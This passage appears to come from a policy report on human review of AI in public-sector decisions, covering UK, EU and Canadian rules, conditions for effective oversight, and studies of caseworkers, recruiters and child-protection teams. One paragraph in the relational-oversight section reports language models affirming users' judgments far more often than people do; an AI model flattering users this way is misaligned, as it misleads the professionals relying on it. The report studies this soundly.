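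All of this is provisional. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), it still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Since 12 May the ICO has also had a legal duty to write a code of practice, which Arnold & Porter does not expect to take effect until 2027 (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they need not do with ordinary guidance. For now, the draft matters mainly because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents it as a basis for that code.

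### Parliament's human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a similar view of token reviewers in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a token reviewer does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form their own objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's answer.

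The committee's standard requires more than the ICO's. A caseworker can have full authority to reject a risk score, and the training to understand it, and still be unable to judge the file independently once she has seen the word "high". Meeting the committee's standard might mean having her record her own view before she sees the score, which few services do. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering that the reviewer must also have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. The Polish clerks mostly had neither the time nor the backing to do this.

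The committee's larger proposal was a new AI Bill with a dedicated regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which announced the report, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that people should know when AI plays a part in decisions about them. The Government had two months to reply. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline has passed "with no commitments". It has since joined others in writing to the Prime Minister. The committee's words therefore have no legal force of their own, although a judge or the ICO may find them useful when deciding what "meaningful" should mean.

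### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend on what a system is for, and they apply whether the system decides or only advises. If a system counts as high-risk, the company that supplies it (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) both have duties.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, either by building the means of oversight into the product or by telling the deployer what to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is behaving oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Dutch data protection authority, which had investigated the childcare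 risk model, drew on the article in its work on human intervention under the GDPR. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), it reads the article as treating human involvement as a protection against the harm that algorithms can do.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A software company can provide an override button, but the deployer has to give a benefits officer enough time to review the file. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions. The British rules have no similar duty to tell people about a system that only helps make a decision.

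Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on caseloads. One could argue that "support" includes time, and for an office like the Polish job centres it would have to, but an authority under pressure could take the word to mean a training video and a telephone helpline. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies who this person is or how to meet the requirement. That complaint is reasonable about Article 26 but a little unfair about Article 14, which is fairly specific about what the person must be able to do.

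An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The central entry for public services covers systems that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other entries cover triaging emergency patients, assessing students, and certain uses in policing, asylum and the courts.

These rules cover fewer systems than the list suggests, because a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does only a narrow or supporting job, such as preparing material for a person's assessment. The exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. For example, the supplier of an AI transcription tool could argue that drafting a write-up of a home visit to a woman who has had a fall is only preparation. That argument would fail if the tool also rated her risk of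 another fall and the council used the rating to decide what help she should have.

The Act's other limit is its definition of AI. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's division sum or Poland's points table.

The duties on high-risk uses of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, and McClune gives December 2027 as the new date. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities had until August 2030 to comply for systems they were already using. A Dutch or Polish claimant who faces a risk score today can rely on the GDPR, but not yet on Articles 14 and 26 of the Act.

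The table applies both sets of rules to systems already described, as if each system were running in the UK now or in the EU once the Act's duties begin. None of the answers in the table comes from a court.

| System | UK rules on solely automated decisions | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Probably apply to debts that no officer examined | Probably don't apply, because people wrote the rule |
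| Dutch risk model | Don't apply to the final decision if staff properly assessed it; arguable for the choice of whom to check | Probably apply |
| Polish profiling | Probably apply where clerks accepted the profile without considering it | Probably don't apply, because people set the points |
| Universal Credit selection model | Depend on whether selection for review is a significant decision | Would probably apply if an EU country used it |
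| AI transcription tool | Usually don't apply | May not apply if the tool only prepares material |

### Systems that only advise

The entry for the transcription tool follows from the ICO's draft, in which the regulator says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have a significant effect. That is right for a meeting about an office move, but a summary of a care visit is different, because a funding panel may later rely on its statement that a woman "can manage the stairs". Even then, the summary is not a decision under Article 22A. The panel makes the decision, and because its members discuss her case with care, their involvement is meaningful by any of the ICO's criteria, even if the statement about the stairs is false.

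*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the main gap in the British rules: the Article 22C safeguards stop applying once there is meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. Some organisations have designed their systems around this boundary. Writing about the earlier British rules, the law firm Pinsent Masons observed that many AI systems produce recommendations and leave the final decision to a human because the provisions "bite only where decisions are made without any human intervention".

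The boundary also perversely gives residents fewer rights when officers take more care. Suppose two councils use the same model to rank requests for housing support. In one, officers approve the ranking without checking it, while in the other they read each request and often disagree with the model. Under Article 22C, residents of the first council have a right to information about the decision and to contest it, at least if the council admits what its officers are doing, but residents of the second do not. This is a problem because officers who mean well and have full authority can still miss what a model leaves out, and the resident, who knows her own circumstances best, may never learn that there was a model.

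LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal review for London councils, points out that many decisions outside the special rules still require human review and transparency under wider data protection law or other rules for public bodies. Counsel's *Good decision making* notes that benefit claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal against. That explanation could state the facts and the regulation correctly without mentioning that software had referred the claim to the official.

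### The duty to make reasonable inquiries

Huq's proposal for filling the gap comes from a dispute about grammar schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside dropped its predecessor's plan to turn selective grammar schools into comprehensives. It had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to help. The Education Secretary, who could intervene only if the council was acting unreasonably, ordered it to go back to the old plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably without their help.

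Public bodies in England and Wales have been under this "Tameside duty" ever since, whether or not they use computers. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the individual case. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. Because the duty applies to AI that advises officials as much as to automated decisions, it could cover the cases that Article 22C leaves out. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may have trouble defending a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

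A council might rely on AI drafts for most of its care assessments without ever asking which model its supplier used, or whether anyone had tested that model for the kind of gender bias Rickman found in Gemma. A judge might well find that the council had not taken reasonable steps. A more careful social worker would not correct that failure, but managers could have asked the supplier before they signed the contract. The duty falls on the authority as a whole, so it covers the people in charge, whom the test in Article 22A does not cover.

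The problem is that the duty requires little. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the Plantagenet Alliance, a group that included distant relatives of the king, argued unsuccessfully that the Justice Secretary should have consulted more widely. As Huq explains, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make, and that a decision is not unlawful merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. A council that asked its supplier about bias, received a reassuring two-page reply and did nothing more than file it would probably meet this standard.

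Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that such a forgiving standard is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq reports Craig's suggestion that courts might scrutinise decisions more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about that system's reliability. A recent immigration case, *AH and IS*, gives some support to the idea that the duty can become stricter. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses the case, which suggests that the Home Secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry in certain decisions to detain people. But detention takes away a person's liberty, and it would be optimistic to expect the same strictness over a care package or a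 request for an advance on Universal Credit. For those decisions, Craig's worry seems better founded than Huq's confidence in the existing test.

English judges have already faulted a public body for failing to test its software, though under a different duty. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition to scan crowds. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges thought this insufficient and remarked that people also make mistakes in identifying faces. They relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have "due regard" to equality and which courts apply more strictly than the Tameside duty. It helps only where the fault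 may fall on a protected group, so a tool that drops the condition from everybody's sentence about the stairs would not obviously come under it.

*Balajigari* (2019), which Huq cites for another point, may offer claimants more. It involved migrants whose earnings on their visa applications did not match the figures they had given the tax office. The Home Office moved straight from the mismatch to a finding of dishonesty. The Court of Appeal held that it should first have told the applicants what it suspected and given them a chance to explain. This rule of fairness is separate from the duty to inquire. In practice, it requires officials to do what Australia's compliance officers did before Robodebt, when they asked people if there was a simple explanation. An official who must put the suspicion to the claimant can learn about a repaid loan or a second job without understanding the model.

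Both routes depend on somebody bringing a case, usually within three months. A person who doesn't know that AI influenced the decision has no reason to ask how well the authority tested it, so the Tameside duty is a poor substitute for the right to be told about the AI. The duty is most useful before any dispute, because it gives a council's lawyers a reason to insist on evidence about a system before officers start to rely on it.

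### Canada's broader definition

Canada's federal rules largely avoid the gap. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It therefore applies to a risk score even if an official merely considers the score when making a decision.

Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire about its likely effects and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels. The department may let the system decide without direct human involvement on the lower two levels, which cover decisions with little or moderate impact, but a person must make the final decision on the upper two. At every level, the department must test for bias and tell people that a system will play a part, with more notice and fuller explanation as the impact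 rises.

British law gives people special rights when no human took a meaningful part in a decision. Canada's directive bases the amount of human involvement on what is at stake, and departments must give notice regardless of that amount. A department can still meet the requirements for higher-stakes decisions with an official who agrees with everything, so nominal review remains possible. But adding such an official doesn't exempt the system from the rules, so the directive removes that incentive to pretend a human is meaningfully involved.

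Although its definition is broad, the directive is an internal policy that the Treasury Board enforces on federal departments, and it does not bind the provinces. It covers employment insurance, which is federal. Social assistance and child protection, where a caseworker is most likely to read a score or a draft about a family, are mostly provincial.

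## What does a reviewer need in order to correct a wrong output?

Canada's directive can require a person to make the final decision, but such a rule can't ensure that the person notices mistakes. Reviewers depend on their employer and the software for some of what they need, and have to supply the rest, such as attention, themselves. Researchers and regulators have drawn up several lists of these conditions, which overlap enough to show a council or benefits office what to check before it relies on its reviewers.

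### The four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most fully developed list of conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They reason that if the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, a person can do that reliably only if she has causal power (some action would avert the harm), epistemic access (she knows that the harm is coming and which action would avert it), self-control (she is able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (she wants to carry it out). They define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions.

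The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Its briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), gives the same list with one condition changed. It also distinguishes two words that Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. Oversight is "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing harm. Both definitions depend on results, whereas the ICO's draft test for British organisations depends on what a reviewer can do and what she takes into account. Oversight by a well-trained officer with full authority who never catches an error could therefore pass the ICO's test but meet neither EDPS definition.

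Causal power means that the reviewer can change the output or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing software that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only look like choices, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an office where nobody acts on what the reviewer writes. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

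A reviewer needs what philosophers call epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what can go wrong, how she can intervene and what will follow if she does. For example, a social worker who visited a woman after a fall knows enough to check a sentence about the woman's stairs in an assessment, but the manager who signs it off does not. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input. With an AI transcription tool, the input is the conversation itself, and skill in reading drafts can't make up for not having it.

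The system's answer can also bias reviewers, because someone who has already seen "high risk" tends to notice the evidence for it. Sterz and colleagues suggest having reviewers form their own view first, but this may not be enough. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports a trial with doctors in which that order did not improve performance.

Reviewers can also lose the knowledge they need over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears down the thinking skills that oversight depends on. Their position paper is about AI agents and relies on research into automation in other fields, but the concern also applies to care records. An experienced social worker who knows exactly what belongs in an assessment when the tool is introduced may be less sure after five years of editing its drafts, and her replacement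 may never have written an assessment from scratch.

A reviewer needs self-control, by which Sterz and colleagues mean the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. She can't do this if she is exhausted or if the job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander. Self-control is harder when the software is nearly always right, because it is then rational to attend to something else. A long run without trouble can also produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The EDPS describes one remedy from X-ray security screening, where software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them.

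The EDPS replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the reviewer can override the system when she ought to. An official may have the means to override the system and the knowledge to judge its output, yet hold back because she fears the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. In Poland, according to the EDPS, some job centre managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. The clerks who obeyed may have been alert, so their problem was intimidation rather than the tiredness that self-control addresses. A service can easily have both problems.

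Finally, the reviewer must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist who oversees university admissions software and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts between two parts of a job are more common. A recruiter may have to guard against unfairness but also interview only the strongest candidates, and will feel torn if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

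Employers create many of these conflicts. The EDPS says that targets led Robodebt staff to put the volume of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, though that can explain only the debts that an officer handled. It also cites experiments on recruitment and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. More hopefully, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

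Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A clerk who lacks any of them is therefore ineffective and not morally to blame. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating this as a legal definition.

### Where the lists differ

Crick, the government scientific adviser, wanted reviewers to have practical power to act on their own view. He tests an oversight arrangement for controllability, authority and contestability. If it fails any of these tests, he argues, a human in the loop can hide the fact that the organisation has in effect handed the decision to the AI. He thinks control depends on people, software and rules together. An override button gives little assurance if nobody understands how the system tends to fail, or if the necessary information reaches the right person too late.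 Authority depends on whether the organisation's rules let the reviewer act. Contestability requires that the person affected by the decision knows AI played a part, understands enough to challenge the decision, and has somewhere effective to take the challenge.

Every list includes power and knowledge. In an analysis of Article 14 summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink calls them "authority" and "comprehension", and adds the overseer's working environment. The other conditions are less settled. Crick's three tests don't obviously cover motives, so a bored reviewer with all the necessary powers and documents might pass them, although Crick does cite work by the legal scholar Johann Laux on the incentives that institutions create.

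The four conditions leave out the person affected. Sterz and colleagues treat the woman who fell as someone whose interests the reviewer should weigh. But she certainly knows about the stairs, and if she reads the draft she may correct it without any training in AI. The EDPS recommends appeals and feedback forms, but does not make them a condition of effective oversight. Crick is right to include her, as long as nobody uses her right to object as an excuse for a weak check. Many people who need care are too ill or unsure of themselves to dispute a council's paperwork.

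Sterz and colleagues also leave time and competence out of their definition, because both matter only through their effects on the four conditions. Time pressure reduces what a reviewer can find out, and if she has only a split second to override an output, she loses the power to do so as well. Time still deserves its own line in a practical list, because a manager can measure minutes far more easily than epistemic access. The table lists signs that a manager could look for in an ordinary week.

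| What effective review needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Corrections go into a comments box, and the next team works from the original draft |
| Knowledge of the case and the system | The reviewer can open the draft but not the recording, transcript or earlier notes |
| Attention | Approvals speed up sharply towards the end of a shift |
| Freedom to disagree | Staff must justify an override but can accept a draft without giving a reason |
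| The intention to find errors | Targets count the drafts that staff approve, and nobody counts the errors they find |
| Enough time | The usual approval takes less time than reading the draft would |
| A way for the person affected to object | She never sees the draft, or doesn't know that software wrote it |

The two closest lists differ on the duty to justify overrides. The EDPS suggests that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output, which would help a supplier fix recurring faults. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after every override may let a bad output through, though being answerable can also make them more careful. The Polish clerks had a similar incentive, since only a refusal could get them into trouble. A service could keep the benefit by asking operators for a line of explanation whether they accept or reject an output, perhaps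 in a share of cases. Those who accept would say what they checked first. This takes time, which is another condition on the list, but the extra work would no longer fall only on those who disagree.

None of the lists specifies how fully its conditions must be met. Sterz and colleagues keep their terms vague on purpose, because a factory and a hospital need different things, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. It is also easy to meet a condition only on paper. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux imagined giving a colleague two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticking off the requirement to instruct her well. He said he would have to test whether she followed the instructions to know whether they worked, and he accepted that such tests are slow and costly. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta makes a related distinction for civil liability,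 in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She separates whether the operator was really able to control the process from whether the operator did so.

### What review removes and what it adds

Suppose a council's AI tool writes 1,000 draft assessments and 50 of them contain a serious error. The reviewer spots 30 of the 50 (60%) and corrects 27 of those 30 (90%), leaving 23 bad records. But she also changes some drafts that were right, perhaps because she misremembers a visit or confuses two families. If she introduces errors into 1% of the 950 correct drafts, she adds nine or ten bad records, and the council ends up with 32 or 33. Her review has reduced the number of bad records by about a third, even though she spotted 60% of the original errors.

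Now suppose she spots only 20% of the errors. She corrects nine and leaves 41. Adding the same nine or ten spoiled drafts brings the total to 50 or 51 bad records. The council has paid for 1,000 reviews and has about as many bad records as it would have had without them. These rates are invented, and a service can find out which case it is in only by measuring its own.

The general formula is:

**B = N × [p(1 − dc) + (1 − p)s]**

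- B is the number of bad records after review.
- N is the number of drafts, here 1,000.
- p is the share of drafts with a serious error, here 0.05.
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer spots, 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.
- c is the share of spotted errors that she successfully corrects, here 0.9.
- s is the share of sound drafts that she spoils, here 0.01.

The first part in the brackets gives the errors that survive review and the second gives the errors that review creates. Review reduces the number of bad records only if pdc is greater than (1 − p)s. With the figures above, the reviewer has to spot just over 21% of the errors to meet that condition.

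That threshold rises as the software improves. Suppose a new version makes a serious error in only 10 drafts out of 1,000, and the reviewer still spoils 1% of the sound ones. Even if she spots all ten errors, she corrects nine and spoils about ten other drafts, so the council is slightly worse off than if nobody had looked. She is also less likely to spot the errors, because she has less reason to expect them. Rather than urge her to be more vigilant, the council would then do better to make it harder to alter a sound draft by mistake, for example by asking her to link each change to a passage in the transcript.

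The conditions affect different terms in the formula. Access to the recording and a rested mind mainly raise d. Real power raises c, because a correction has no effect unless it reaches the file. A badly designed job can raise s, and Sterz and colleagues mention people who override outputs to feel needed. A manager who simply tells staff to reject more drafts may raise both d and s and end up with more bad records.

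An average can also hide which kinds of error get through. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are contradictions inside the draft and 20 are omissions, like the missing daughter. A reviewer without the transcript might spot 90% of the contradictions but only 15% of the omissions. She would catch 30 of the 50 errors, the same 60% as before, but 17 of the 20 she missed would be omissions. She would look just as competent in the council's statistics, but would give little protection to people whose circumstances the tool had left out.

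The formula weights all bad records equally, which is a serious simplification. If the errors a reviewer removes would have led to people losing their care, and the errors she adds are mostly slips that somebody will soon notice, review may still be worthwhile at a 20% detection rate. The formula also leaves out the value of her explaining the decision or hearing someone out.

### When knowledge and power belong to different people

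The formula and the four conditions both describe a single reviewer checking an output. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the match between one person and a machine. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that professional expertise comes from working with others and is not a fixed stock of knowledge that a professional carries from one setting to another. They find evidence of this in fields including radiology, policing and law. If they are right, Banks reasons, the ability to oversee an AI system must also depend on relationships among the professionals who use it, between those professionals and its developers, and between the professionals and the people they make decisions about.

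Social workers who are unsure what to make of a visit often ask a colleague. Banks expects AI to make this rarer, because a precise score or a fluent draft makes it seem that nothing is left to discuss. The essay cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. Professionals who get used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from one another. This is a plausible prediction, but the study measured how models respond to people's own opinions, and drafting a case note is a different task.

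The reviewer's relationship with developers is easier to connect to errors. When the social worker restores "if my daughter's here", she corrects one record. If she can tell the supplier that the tool keeps dropping conditions, and the supplier fixes it, every later draft improves, which lowers p in the formula instead of raising d. Banks describes professionals who help to collect and repair data, and who monitor models alongside technologists. Few councils give frontline staff time for this work.

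The existing lists already cover much of this. Sterz and colleagues include team oversight among the circumstances that can affect a reviewer. The EDPS recommends that a second person check critical decisions, and that workers' representatives and affected communities help design systems. Crick's contestability covers part of the relationship with the person affected. A defender of the four conditions could reply to Banks that colleagues, suppliers and residents are simply the sources of a reviewer's knowledge and some of her power.

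That reply fails when no one person meets all the conditions. In the case of the stairs, the social worker has the knowledge and the funding panel has the power. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but only if each of them has power, knowledge and self-control, so nobody here is individually an effective overseer. Yet if a panel member rings the social worker, the two of them can correct the record in five minutes. Whether they speak depends on things outside any list of personal conditions, such as whether the panel knows who wrote the assessment and whether its members feel foolish asking. Sterz and colleagues say their definition could be adapted to groups, but they have not done so, and the objection still holds on this point.

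Banks's account has the opposite weakness, because it gives a service no way to tell when its relationships are good enough. Adding reviewers does not automatically improve checking. The EDPS prefers a second reviewer who does not know the first one's decision over one who does, where independent judgment matters. Two friendly colleagues who each assume the other has read the transcript may catch less than one reviewer who knows she is working alone. Banks says that professional relationships matter most when they involve conflict, which gives some protection against colleagues becoming too comfortable to challenge each other, but it is hard to write conflict into a procedure.

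A council could still derive checks from the relational account. It could count how often the panel contacts the author of an assessment before deciding, look up what the supplier did about the last ten faults that staff reported, and find out how many corrections from residents were added to the file.

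## How often do people catch errors in AI advice?

How often reviewers catch errors varies widely between kinds of work. In an experiment with American benefits caseworkers, those who saw a wrong suggestion from a chatbot gave the right answer less than one time in five. In a Colorado child protection office, staff rarely changed their minds because of a computer's risk score, whether or not the score was good.

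Researchers need to know which advice was wrong to count the errors that people catch. This is easy in an experiment, where they can plant the errors, but hard in real cases. If a child scores 19 out of 20 for risk and then lives safely at home, the score wasn't necessarily wrong, because it only gave the odds. Field studies therefore tend to record how often staff agree with the advice, or whether families fare better afterwards. Like the Polish override rate, the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are failing.

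### Child protection teams that kept to their own view

Researchers rarely get to hear officials discuss a risk score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate or close 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county was testing a tool that used 460 pieces of information from child welfare and benefits records to give each child a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, which was below 5% for children who scored under 9 and 35% for those who scored 20. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score.

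Teams spent about 12 minutes on a report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed them and reached a view before opening the score. If the score matched their view, they moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me."

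When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it put too much weight on a family's past or a parent's drinking, and that it lacked context. Some of this criticism was correct, because the tool did not use the new report. In one case a child had been injured in a fight with her mother, but the score did not account for the injury. But caseworkers also wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

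Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had meant to close the report but decided to follow it up after seeing a 16 or a 20. Across all the reports, there was no statistically significant association between the score and the decision. This is a little surprising, because if the score measured the same danger the team was judging, even a team that never looked at the score would have investigated more of the high-scoring families. The likely reason is that the score predicted removal over the next two years, while the team was deciding whether this week's allegation needed a visit.

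Douglas County had teams form their own view before they saw the score, the order that Sterz and colleagues suggest as a protection against bias. This may have kept the teams from deferring to the tool, but it also left the tool with almost no influence on their decisions. It is uncertain whether that was good for children, because we can't tell from the transcripts which decisions were right. Caseworkers may not do well enough alone. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that most children whom the American authorities confirm as victims of maltreatment for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

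The study covers one county early in its use of one tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch the recordings. A larger trial elsewhere found that a score had more effect. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score along with the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. The trial found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

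In both counties, people mainly acted on scores at the top of the range. The effect might have been larger in Northampton because supervisors had the score from the start, or because they were choosing what help to give instead of whether to open a case. A comparison of two counties can't show which explanation is right. The fall in later reports is encouraging and shows that the scores helped people decide, but it doesn't show that people noticed when a score was wrong.

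### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In the experiment on recruitment and lending that the EDPS cited, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre knowingly gave some professionals discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first had about 500 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany compared pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals were paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

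About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals with advice chose the applicant the model recommended most strongly only 55% of the time, whichever model they had, compared with the 50% expected from picking one of the two applicants at random.

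The professionals' apparent independence did not lead to good results. Whether they worked alone or had advice, they did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Bankers with the generic model lent 100 points at a time and got back 110 on average, when they would have got back 120 by always following the model. Professionals with this model lost most of the benefit of its advice but still picked up some of its bias, choosing fewer Italians. Male professionals, who had slightly favoured women when they chose alone, favoured men when they had this model.

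If a model changes one in twenty of a recruiter's choices, she will not notice the effect in her own decisions, but across thousands of applications it amounts to discrimination. The fair model removed the gender bias among men, but German professionals still preferred German applicants.

People followed biased advice more readily in a University of Washington experiment on hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices shifted to match the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so the files gave participants no basis for questioning the suggestions.

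### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement from benefits work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average, from non-profit organisations that help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, based on mistakes that auditors find in real cases. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

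Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right on average, compared with 57% for those who used the worst chatbots and 76% for those who used the best.

The average does not show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| What the caseworker saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
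| No suggestion | 38% |
| A right suggestion | 73% |
| A wrong suggestion | 18.5% |

Random guessing would have got 20% to 25% of answers right, so caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than chance. Accuracy fell most on the four easiest questions. Caseworkers got about three quarters of those right on their own, and a wrong suggestion cut that by roughly two thirds. Most of them evidently knew the right answer or could work it out, but abandoned it when they saw a wrong suggestion.

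On these figures, a chatbot can raise average accuracy even though it lowers accuracy so much when it is wrong. If it is right on a share *a* of such questions, caseworkers will get about 73*a* + 18.5(1 − *a*) per cent of them right. When *a* is about 0.36, this equals the 38% they get right alone. A chatbot that was wrong on more than half of these questions could therefore still improve a service's overall accuracy. The service's managers would see the improvement, but some clients would get wrong answers to questions that a caseworker would have got right without help.

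The same caseworkers also turned down good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of hard questions correctly, although they could have scored 100% by agreeing every time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement rate did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. How accurate they thought the chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it really was. Someone who agrees at the same rate with every chatbot will seem gullible with a bad one and stubborn with a good one.

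The test was artificial. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to look anything up, the questions were deliberately difficult, and no client suffered from a wrong answer. At work, a caseworker with doubts could open the policy manual. But caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question, and more than a third failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept those people in the main results because they thought including distracted caseworkers better reflected real working conditions.

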